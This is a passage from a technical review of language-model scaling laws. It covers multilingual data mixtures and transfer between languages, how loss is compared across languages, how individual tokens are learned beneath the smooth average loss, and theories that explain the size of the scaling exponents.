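L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × p^(−γ)

The exponent γ stayed the same across model and dataset sizes but differed between families. The losses in the last column are for models with 397 million parameters:

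| Family | γ | Rise in loss when the share halves | Loss when trained alone, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 0.068 | 4.8% | 2.83 |
| Romance | 0.080 | 5.7% | 2.19 |
| Slavic | 0.094 | 6.7% | 1.31 |
| Sino-Tibetan (Chinese only) | 0.109 | 7.8% | 1.56 |
| Indic | 0.131 | 9.5% | 0.64 |

The formula can't hold at every scale, because the factor for a family's share of the data also multiplies the irreducible loss. It predicts that a family with a tenth of the data would stay 17% to 35% above its single-family loss even with unlimited parameters and text, although a tenth of an unlimited dataset is still unlimited. The translation law avoids this problem because its irreducible loss, E, doesn't depend on the share.

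He and colleagues also assumed that a family's loss depends only on its own share. In their test, the loss on Romance languages hardly changed when they varied the proportions of Germanic and Slavic text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found an exception. They trained two models on 50% Chinese text, and nearly all the rest was Spanish in one and Japanese in the other. The loss on Chinese was much lower with Japanese, which belongs to a different family but shares many words with Chinese.

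Cao and colleagues therefore replaced p with a weighted sum of all the languages' shares. Each weight measures how much a language lowers the target language's loss, averaged over the different sets of languages it could join. The weights were nearly the same for models with 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.99 for pairs of different languages, so a lab can estimate them on a small model to save compute.

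### The ATLAS study

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, with more than 400 languages in the training data. Part of the study measured transfer between pairs of languages. The researchers trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a target language and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language, then compared how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss:

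score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the single-language model)

A score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt, because the bilingual model saw just as much target text as the monolingual one. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so the typical pair interfered slightly. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets. A pair's score in one direction was a poor predictor of its score in the other (correlation −0.11).

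The full matrix has 1,444 entries (38 × 38 languages), but only about 90 come from bilingual training runs. Longpre and colleagues estimated the rest from how a multilingual model's losses changed when they fine-tuned it on one language. In cross-validation, this method explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

Their main formula gives text in other languages a fraction of the weight of text in the target language, with a separate fraction for each of the most important other languages. It predicted the largest models' loss well (R² of 0.89), while He and colleagues' formula did worse than predicting the average loss every time.

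### What doubling the number of languages costs

A second ATLAS formula includes the number of languages, K:

L = E + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens per language. The fitted φ is 0.11, so each added language takes up some capacity. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own. To keep the loss constant when the number of languages grows by a factor r, compute has to grow by

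r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β) = r^0.97

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters covers ten languages, with 20 billion tokens of each. By the 6ND rule, training takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations. The ATLAS rule gives these requirements for 20 languages:

| | 10 languages | 20 languages | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.18 billion | 1.18 |
| Tokens per language | 20 billion | 16.6 billion | 0.83 |
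| Total tokens | 200 billion | 331 billion | 1.66 |
| Training operations | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.35 × 10^21 | 1.96 |

The languages' competition for capacity almost cancels out the benefit of transfer between them. Training one model on all 20 languages takes only about 2% less compute than training the original billion-parameter model and a second one on the ten new languages. The saving in storage is larger, because the combined model has 1.18 billion parameters and the two separate models have 2 billion in total. The rule assumes that the original model divided its compute well, that every language gets the same amount of text and that no text repeats.

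Other training setups can need much less compute than the ATLAS rule predicts. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 configurations with up to 200 languages and 32 expert sub-networks. In one comparison, after an increase from 50 to 200 languages, restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times as much compute, whereas the ATLAS rule gives 3.8 times for a fourfold increase. Much of the difference arises because Dag and colleagues gave languages with less text a smaller share of the training data, so keeping the same number of tokens for each original language took only 1.75 times as much compute.

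The average also obscured declines in individual languages. At 1.92 times the compute, 32 of the 50 original languages still did worse than before. A configuration that restored all of them to their earlier performance used 2.32 times the compute.

Extra experts reduced interference. With tokens per language held equal, expanding from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts. Experts made this increase 83% smaller in the main runs, and 66% to 84% smaller across three random seeds at one model size.

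Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse of multilinguality in models with 3 billion parameters. They kept English at 40 billion tokens, and the loss on English was 2.678 nats with both 25 and 400 other languages. This was a mild test, because the other languages shared a fixed 60 billion tokens in their natural proportions and the added ones had very little text. When they gave small languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

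*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) also suggests that the curse isn't inevitable. By its theorem, the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the network, and the same study still found a curse in practice.

### Comparing loss across languages

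In the table of language families, the loss on Germanic text is over four times the loss on Indic text, mostly because the tokenizer cuts Indic scripts into many small, predictable pieces. This gap affects how training data is divided among the families. He and colleagues' formula gave Indic languages 12% of the data when they minimized the plain sum of the losses, and 30% when they first divided each family's loss by the loss from training on that family alone.

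Within one language, bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compared single-language models with a multilingual one on four languages of southern India. On Tamil, the multilingual model had better perplexity (44.0 against 50.8) but worse bits per byte (0.385 against 0.359). The single-language models had better bits per byte in all four languages.

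Bits per byte can also mislead in comparisons between languages, because extra bytes lower the score even when they add no information. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while an unaccented Latin letter takes one.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with 50 small models trained on translations of the same texts, across ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Ranking the languages by bits per byte nearly reversed their ranking by number of bytes, with a correlation of −0.94. Perplexity depended just as strongly on the number of tokens. The study recommends comparing languages by the total loss on each translated sentence, which had no significant correlation with bytes, characters or tokens. With only ten languages, though, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

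Comparing models across languages is inexact even when the texts are translations of each other. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that two translations are still different texts with different probabilities, and that choosing another valid English version of a sentence can change which model looks better.

Exponents should be easier to compare than losses, because a change of units doesn't affect them. Longpre and colleagues fitted separate laws to models trained on one language, using a loss adjusted for vocabulary and the same exponent for parameters and data. They did this once with a vocabulary made for that language and once with a shared multilingual one:

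| Language | Exponent, own vocabulary | E | Exponent, shared vocabulary | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | 0.46 | 1.08 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Swahili | 0.26 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Changing the vocabulary changed the English exponent by almost as much as the English and French exponents differed. Wherever E changed, it rose or fell with the exponent, as it does in English-only fits when the data can't separate the two. The fitted curves were nearly parallel. These results give little reason to think that loss falls faster in some languages than in others.

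### Languages with little text

Most languages have too little text to train large models without repeating it. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Their curves for Hindi and Swahili bent upwards at large budgets because the models repeated the same text many times. Dag and colleagues found the same problem when they extrapolated to a larger model trained on 200 languages. Discounting repeated text reduced their typical error from 0.32 to 0.17, which is still large.

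Starting from a multilingual model is usually better for these languages. Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuning such a model on one language with training a new 2-billion-parameter model from scratch. Training from scratch overtook fine-tuning only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer with 770 million tokens of Swahili would need about 187 passes over the text to reach even the lower figure. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the multilingual model, but a developer can avoid that training by using a public model.

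The best language to add may depend on how scarce text is in the other languages. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, adding text mainly in English, Russian or both. English and Russian worked about equally well when either made up no more than half the data. Above half, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss.

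## What individual tokens do beneath the smooth average

The average loss can fall smoothly even if no single prediction improves smoothly. Several studies have followed the loss on individual tokens as models grow or train for longer. Predictions of some tokens improve suddenly, many hardly change after early training, and some get worse for a while.

### Loss by position in the context

In an appendix to their 2020 scaling paper, OpenAI researchers split the loss by a token's position in the 1,024-token context. The loss fell as a power law in position, and larger models did better at every position except the first. During training, models learned short-range patterns before long-range ones.

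A model with a lower average loss could still have a higher loss at some positions. Even fairly small models trained with a context of only eight tokens could have a lower loss on the first few tokens than the largest models trained with a context of 1,024. The short-context models could use all their capacity for those early tokens.

The loss at each position is still an average over many different words, so these curves show little about single tokens.

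### Tokens that improve, stagnate or get worse

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tracked how well Meta's OPT models predicted individual tokens. They used six models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Their main test text was the first 2,048 tokens of each of 50 book excerpts, which gave 102,350 predictions.

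A straight line was fitted to each token's perplexity at successive checkpoints. A token counted as upward or downward if the slope was statistically significant. It counted as stagnated if the slope was not significant and its first and last perplexities were within 5% of its average perplexity. These rules covered only about 60% of tokens, and the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

As training continued, loss stagnated on more tokens and rose or fell on fewer. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of its training also stagnated in larger models. Many tokens that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones.

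After the first 10% of training, the perplexity of some tokens rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. In larger models, the perplexity of the same tokens rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The rise in the 1.3-billion-parameter model is guaranteed because the tokens were selected for it, but chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in the larger models. Xia and colleagues found no common feature in the tokens' parts of speech or positions, and they don't know what causes the pattern.

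The curves for different model sizes largely coincide when these results are plotted against average perplexity instead of compute. OPT models with the same average loss therefore made similar predictions on the same tokens. The main exception was the group of tokens that the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse at predicting. Average loss is a fairly good guide to predictions on individual tokens within one family trained on the same data, but this result doesn't extend to models with different training data.

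### Which tokens contribute most of the loss

In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) added up the loss on each vocabulary entry. For a Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters, 5% of the entries accounted for roughly half the total loss. The most frequent entries have a lower loss than average, but they occur so often that their total is large. A rare name can become much easier to predict with almost no effect on the average loss.

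A common word can be easy to predict in one sentence and hard in another, so the loss should also be broken down by individual prediction. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats, which means the model had given them a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

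### Splitting the loss into ranks and probabilities

A model can improve by ranking the correct token higher among its candidates or by giving it a better probability at the same rank. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separated these effects. For each prediction, they counted how many tokens the model rated above the correct one. Let p_e be the share of predictions with a count of e, and Q_e the geometric mean of the probabilities that the correct tokens received in those predictions. If C is the sum of all the Q_e and q_e = Q_e/C, then

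L = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e/q_e) − log C

The first term, error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is first. The second, self-alignment, measures the mismatch between the probabilities and how often each rank is correct. The third depends on the model's overall confidence.

Suppose a model's first choice is right 75% of the time, with a typical probability of 0.8, and its second choice is right the other 25%, with a typical probability of 0.1. The three terms are 0.56, 0.08 and 0.11 nats, and the total loss is 0.74 nats (summed before rounding).

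Yan and colleagues fitted a power law in model size to each term of the loss for 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families. On Wikipedia, the fits explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy, 36% in self-alignment and 2% in confidence, compared with 84% for the whole loss. They conclude that only error-entropy really scales. Its share of the loss was nearly 90% in small models and lower in large ones. They suggest this is why loss curves flatten.

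The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. On C4, the whole loss followed a power law slightly better than error-entropy did in both the Pythia and GPT-2 families. Among Qwen models, self-alignment also fitted a power law well on Wikipedia. An irreducible loss would also explain the flattening. Error-entropy can't follow a pure power law indefinitely either, because it has its own floor. Even a perfect model's first choice is wrong half the time when two continuations are equally common.

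### How sudden gains can add up to a power law

Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and the model either has it or lacks it. In the simplest version of their quantization model, each prediction needs one skill, and the model learns the most frequently needed skills first. Skill number k is needed with probability

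p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by Δ nats on every prediction that needs it. After n skills, the reducible loss is Δ times the combined probability of all the skills still missing. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

L − E ≈ (Δ/Z) × ∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk from n to infinity = Δ/(aZ) × n^(−a)

For a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1/k² and Z is about 1.645. After the model learns 10 skills, 5.8% of predictions still need a skill it lacks. After 100 skills, 0.60% do. If a missing skill adds 1 nat to the loss on each of those predictions, the reducible loss falls from 0.058 to 0.0060 nats, so learning ten times as many skills cuts it to about a tenth. The individual steps soon become too small to see. The tenth skill lowers the average loss by 0.006 nats and the hundredth by 0.00006.

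If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). For data, suppose a skill must appear some fixed number of times in the training text for a model to learn it. Skill n appears about D × p_n times, so the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). With a = 1, going from 10 to 100 skills takes 10 times as many parameters and 100 times as much text.

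In this simple version, the scarcer resource sets the number of skills. Xu and colleagues motivate their coupled formula by assuming instead that parameters and unique text limit that number jointly.

### Tests of the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that meets the model's assumptions. It had 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and each required determining whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Small networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had put the power law into the data.

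The exponents matched less well. With a = 0.4, the predicted exponent for loss against training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45 because rare subtasks took fewer steps than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also notes that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, though it predicts the parameter exponent well.

The quantization model also predicts the data exponent from the parameter exponent. Hoffmann's published parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, reasonably close to the published 0.28. But Epoch AI's refit of the same runs gave a parameter exponent of 0.35, which implies a data exponent of 0.26, while the fitted value was 0.37. Michaud and colleagues considered the published exponents too inconsistent to settle whether the predicted relation holds.

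"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for skills in a real language model using 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. It grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same internal mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The power law for loss against model size in the Pythia family implied that group size should fall with rank at a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot, and the measured slope was −1.24.

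The researchers estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two slopes compatible. But the loss exponent is the steepness of this slope minus 1, so a slope of −1.24 implies an exponent of 0.24, about three times the 0.083 they measured. On the artificial task, where the correct slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The method is therefore too imprecise to be a strong test.

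The evidence from individual tokens in the Pythia models was also mixed. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if predicting most tokens requires many skills, although a gradual process would be a simpler explanation. The study had only one training run per model size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. It also treated skills as independent, but some probably depend on others.

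### Sudden drops during training

A 2026 study at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu used far more data on individual tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to each test token's loss:

loss at step t = final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

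Here σ rises from 0 to 1, τ is the learning time (the middle of the drop), λ sets how sharp the drop is, and Δ is the size of the drop. In the examples shown from three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in each run, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the steps.

The drops had very similar average shapes once the researchers lined them up by learning time. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Combining these times with one shared drop shape reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The same method worked for 50 runs that varied the amount of data and 60 that varied model size, up to about 6 billion parameters.

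Models also learned frequent tokens before rare ones, general prose before code, and tokens that need little context before those that need a lot. The last result agrees with OpenAI's findings on short-range and long-range patterns.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems with all difficulty levels equally common. The average loss then fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, which supports the idea that the mix of difficulties determines the shape of the curve. In another experiment, they gave more weight to text containing many tokens the model was about to learn, and validation loss fell 11% faster.

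These results support part of the quantization model, but they don't show that each drop comes from one distinct skill. An S-shaped curve can also fit a fairly gradual decline, and curves that fit the individual tokens well will add up to the right average whatever causes the drops. Replacing all the individual shapes with one shared shape had little effect on the result, which is stronger evidence.

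Other studies disagree about how sudden learning is. Xia and colleagues found that the behaviour they examined changed steadily during training. But *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues that found breakthroughs in groups of examples even though the average loss showed none. A sudden drop in loss can also follow slow progress inside the network, as in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), where models gradually built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task.

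### Texts that larger models predict worse

Xia and colleagues also looked for whole passages on which larger models do worse, but their first attempts failed. Larger models had lower perplexity even on sequences of random tokens, perhaps because they adapt better to whatever the context contains. They also had lower perplexity on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then generated text with two OPT models. At each step, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's, discarded negative values and chose the next token from what remained. Perplexity on the resulting passages rose with model size, and this held for sizes not used to generate them and for GPT-Neo, a separate model family.

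The passages were grammatical but often made little sense. One began "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". The 1.3-billion-parameter model got better at predicting such text early in training and then got worse, while the smallest model kept improving. This is consistent with the scaling law for human writing, because a model's probabilities for all possible texts of a given length add up to 1. A model that gives more probability to what people write must give less to other texts.

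### What a fall of 0.01 nats can conceal

Very different changes can lower the average loss by exactly 0.01 nats:

| Change in the losses | Change in probability of the correct token |
|---|---|
| Every token improves by 0.01 nats | Rises by 1% |
| 1% of tokens improve by 1 nat | Becomes 2.7 times as high for those tokens |
| 0.2% of tokens improve by 5 nats | Rises from 0.5% to 74%, for example |
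| Half the tokens improve by 0.10 nats and half get worse by 0.08 | Rises by 11% for half and falls by 8% for the other half |

Important changes can have an even smaller effect on the average loss. If a model learns a skill needed in one prediction out of 10,000, and the probability of the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.00045 nats. That is far less than the variation between random seeds in OpenAI's 2020 sweep.

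*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes a slowdown in training to what it calls zero-sum learning, in which updates that help with some examples hurt others, so the effects can cancel out. It finds that scaling up reduces this problem.

Average loss can fall because of small improvements on most tokens or large ones on a few, and you can't tell which from the average alone. Finding out which tokens changed requires the losses of the earlier and later models on every token of the same text, and preferably several training runs to rule out noise. OpenAI and Anthropic published only averages for their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell which kind of improvement produced the falls in 2026.

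## Theories of the exponents and tests on artificial data

The quantization model derives its power law by assuming that how often different skills are needed already follows a power law. A full theory would have to explain why loss follows a power law, why the exponents for language are so far below the 0.5 or 1 found in classical statistics, and what sets their values.

### The dimension of the data

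Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. A network's input may consist of thousands of numbers, but training may map it onto a surface with far fewer independent directions. The number of directions, d, is the data's intrinsic dimension. Suppose that N parameters let the network divide this surface into about N pieces and fit a flat approximation to each. The pieces have sides of length N^(−1/d). The error of a flat approximation grows as the square of that length, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so

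L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the length of the pieces cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth but requires 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension. That is 16 times as many if d is 4 and about a trillion times as many if d is 40. A high dimension would therefore explain both the small exponents and the long range of the power law.

To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the trained networks, and the estimate closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. When they added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, the exponent depended only on the six-input teacher. They had predicted this because a network can learn the two parts separately.

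The result for language was much less precise, and the theory gives only a loose lower limit on the exponent. The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. The theory allows this, because the exponent can exceed 4/d when the function has a simpler structure than the theory assumes. But the 2020 fit had no constant term. Epoch AI's refitted exponent of 0.35 implies a dimension of about 11, which makes the measured dimension at least eight times the implied one. The true gap may be larger, because the measurement method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20.

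In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues extended the argument to data. More examples leave smaller gaps between neighbouring points on the surface, so the data exponent should also be proportional to 1/d. They call this the resolution-limited regime. In their variance-limited regime, loss follows the 1/D decline that classical theory predicts for a fixed model.

Bahri and colleagues also analyzed linear models, where the power law comes from the features of the data. If the variance of the i-th largest feature falls as i^(−(1+a)), the loss falls with exponent a in both parameters and data. In their image experiments, merging the classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but changing the images or adding noise to them had a strong effect on the exponents.

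### Rare features

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner that could have a small exponent. Each example has one feature, such as a word, which fully determines the correct answer. The learner memorizes every answer it sees and fails only on features it hasn't met. If feature i has probability p_i, the expected error after D examples is

error = Σ p_i × (1 − p_i)^D

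Most of the error comes from features with a probability near 1/D, because much more common features have almost certainly appeared in the training data already and much rarer ones contribute little. If the probability p_i of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+a)), the error falls as D^(−a/(1+a)), the same data exponent as in the quantization model.

With a = 0.1, the exponent is 0.09, close to the 0.095 that OpenAI fitted in 2020. Hutter's formula then gives an error rate of about 34% after a million examples and 18% after a billion, because very rare features together account for much of the probability.

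In Hutter's model, if the feature probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. If there are finitely many equally common features, the error falls exponentially with D. Many kinds of data therefore lead to a power law, but an exponent below 1 requires probabilities that decline slowly, for example as a power law.

Hutter's learner can't generalize from one feature to another, and it can't explain scaling with N because it has no parameter count. The learning curve can also have a different shape when the data has more structure. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built from nested rules, for which the curve is S-shaped because the learner needs a certain amount of data to infer the rules.

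*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) links word frequencies to loss in several steps. It starts from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. This leads to Heaps' law, which states that the number of different words grows as a power of the length of the text. The paper then connects that growth to the slow decline of entropy with context and to neural scaling.

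### Crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) traces the power law to the network's width, m, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A model with a width of a few thousand may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, so it can't give each token a direction perpendicular to all the others. It can still represent them all if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, because activating one feature partly activates others.

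Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress up to 10,240 features into m values and then reconstruct them. They used weight decay to control how much the features' representations overlapped. With little overlap (weak superposition), the network represented the most common features and ignored the rest. The loss then depended on the total frequency of the ignored features, so it followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

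With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from interference. Geometry limits how small the interference can be. Among ν unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

(ν − m) / (m × (ν − 1))

This is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors, it is 0.00098 at a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 at a width of 2,000. The loss therefore fell roughly as 1/m, including when the feature frequencies fell exponentially or linearly. It fell faster only when the frequencies followed a steep power law.

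Liu and colleagues then examined four families of public models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 when the fit included a constant. In DeepMind's 2022 models, the parameter count N grew as about m^2.52. A width exponent of 1 would give a parameter exponent of 1/2.52, or 0.40, reasonably close to the refitted 0.35.

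But the figure of 2.52 reflects how DeepMind chose to add width and depth, so the theory doesn't predict the parameter exponent by itself. Wider public models also tend to be deeper, which makes it hard to attribute their lower loss to reduced interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes changing the width or the feature statistics and testing whether interference predicts the change in loss. It also points out that the small networks only have to reproduce their inputs, whereas a language model has to predict the next token.

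### Predicting the data exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurements of the text. They argue that more training data lets a model use words further back.

First, they measure how strongly tokens n positions apart are correlated. They take the difference between how often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance and how often it would occur by chance, then summarize all the pairs by the strongest pattern among them. This correlation falls as n^(−b). Random noise in an estimate from D tokens is proportional to 1/√D, so the correlation stands out only if

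n^(−b) > constant / √D

The furthest distance at which the model can learn anything useful, its horizon, therefore grows as D^(1/(2b)).

The second measurement is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. They assume that it approaches its final value as n^(−g), a version of Hilberg's hypothesis. If the model predicts almost as well as possible from the text within its horizon, its reducible loss falls as the horizon to the power −g. Combining the two steps gives

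L − E ∝ D^(−g/(2b))

For example, if g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, doubling the horizon requires about 3.4 (2^1.76) times as much text and removes 20% of the reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103. They estimated the entropies from the losses of well-trained models at each context length, since counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. They then trained transformers on growing amounts of data, using models large enough that size didn't limit the loss:

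| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent, g | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent, b | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Fitted, first 5 points of the learning curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted, longest range reported | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The formula agrees well with the learning curves, even though the researchers didn't adjust it to fit them. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent drifts downwards as they include larger datasets. They expect this kind of departure once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context.

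The formula also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will coincide if each loss is multiplied by n^g and the amount of data is divided by n^(2b). The curves did coincide in most of the experiments. One exception was a Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with b between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured value.

These exponents aren't comparable with Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28. The formula describes reducible loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues obtained both g and the data exponents by fitting power laws without a constant, so both are apparent exponents. The test can still work, because omitting the constant reduces both by the same factor at a given loss.

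The two assumed power laws are also only approximate. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites a proof that tree-structured grammars produce correlations that fall as a power of distance. In real text from WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, and the prediction uses only the first. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) finds that the entropy estimated with Qwen and Llama models falls faster than a power law at short contexts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) cautions that entropy estimates converge very slowly, so an apparent power law could result from the limited length of the text.

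The prediction also requires a model that quickly learns to use everything within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens in one TinyStories model, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks can beat the predicted rate because their design builds in some of the languages' structure, so the text alone doesn't always determine the exponent.

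### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on data without power laws. They created a graph of 8,192 points and joined each pair with the same small probability, which gave about 53,000 links. They then generated the training data with random walks, in which each step goes to a neighbour chosen with equal probability. The points served as tokens, and the transformer learned to predict the next one. Most points in such a graph have a similar number of neighbours, and correlations along the walk fall exponentially with distance.

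The loss still followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than the best exponential's when the number of parameters varied, and about 24 times smaller when the amount of data varied. On a graph with 1,000 points, both exponents were close to 0.7. A graph whose links follow a power law gave similar results.

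The researchers then made the data gradually more like real language. They generated sequences from a model that knows only which token tends to follow which, and from transformers with one or two layers trained on web text. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer models with the same main training settings:

| Training data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
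| Sequences based on pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Longer-range structure clearly lowers the parameter exponent, although the exponent hardly changes between the last three rows. Training choices also affect it. The parameter exponent for web text was 0.35 with a longer context, larger batches and a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. A theory in which the data alone sets the exponent can't explain this difference, although both averages also varied considerably with the amount of data.

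The exponents that a theory has to match also depend on the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can more than halve them. The additive formula gives a single data exponent of 0.37 for the recovered DeepMind runs, but when they fitted each model size separately, the exponent ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. The separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error, partly because they had many more coefficients.

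### Must the data contain power laws?

The random walks show that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, at least over the range tested, but not that exponents as small as those for language can arise this way. Hutter's model also gives a power law for exponentially distributed features, with an exponent of 1. Counting the transitions in a random walk gives the same exponent for data. The transformer's exponent of 0.75 is lower, and neither argument explains why.

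The power law in N can hold only over a limited range, because the graph of 8,192 points has only about 107,000 possible transitions and a large enough model could store them all. Fitting better than a single exponential is also fairly weak evidence for a power law, since a sum of several exponentials with different rates can resemble a power law over a limited range.

Some of the theories are compatible because they deal with different resources. Interference could limit the loss when the network is too narrow, and the horizon limits it when text is scarce. The theories based on geometry and on rare features also overlap because in Bahri and colleagues' linear models, a smooth surface produces a power law in the features. But Barkeshli and colleagues note that random walks have no obvious smooth surface, so geometry is an unlikely explanation for their results.

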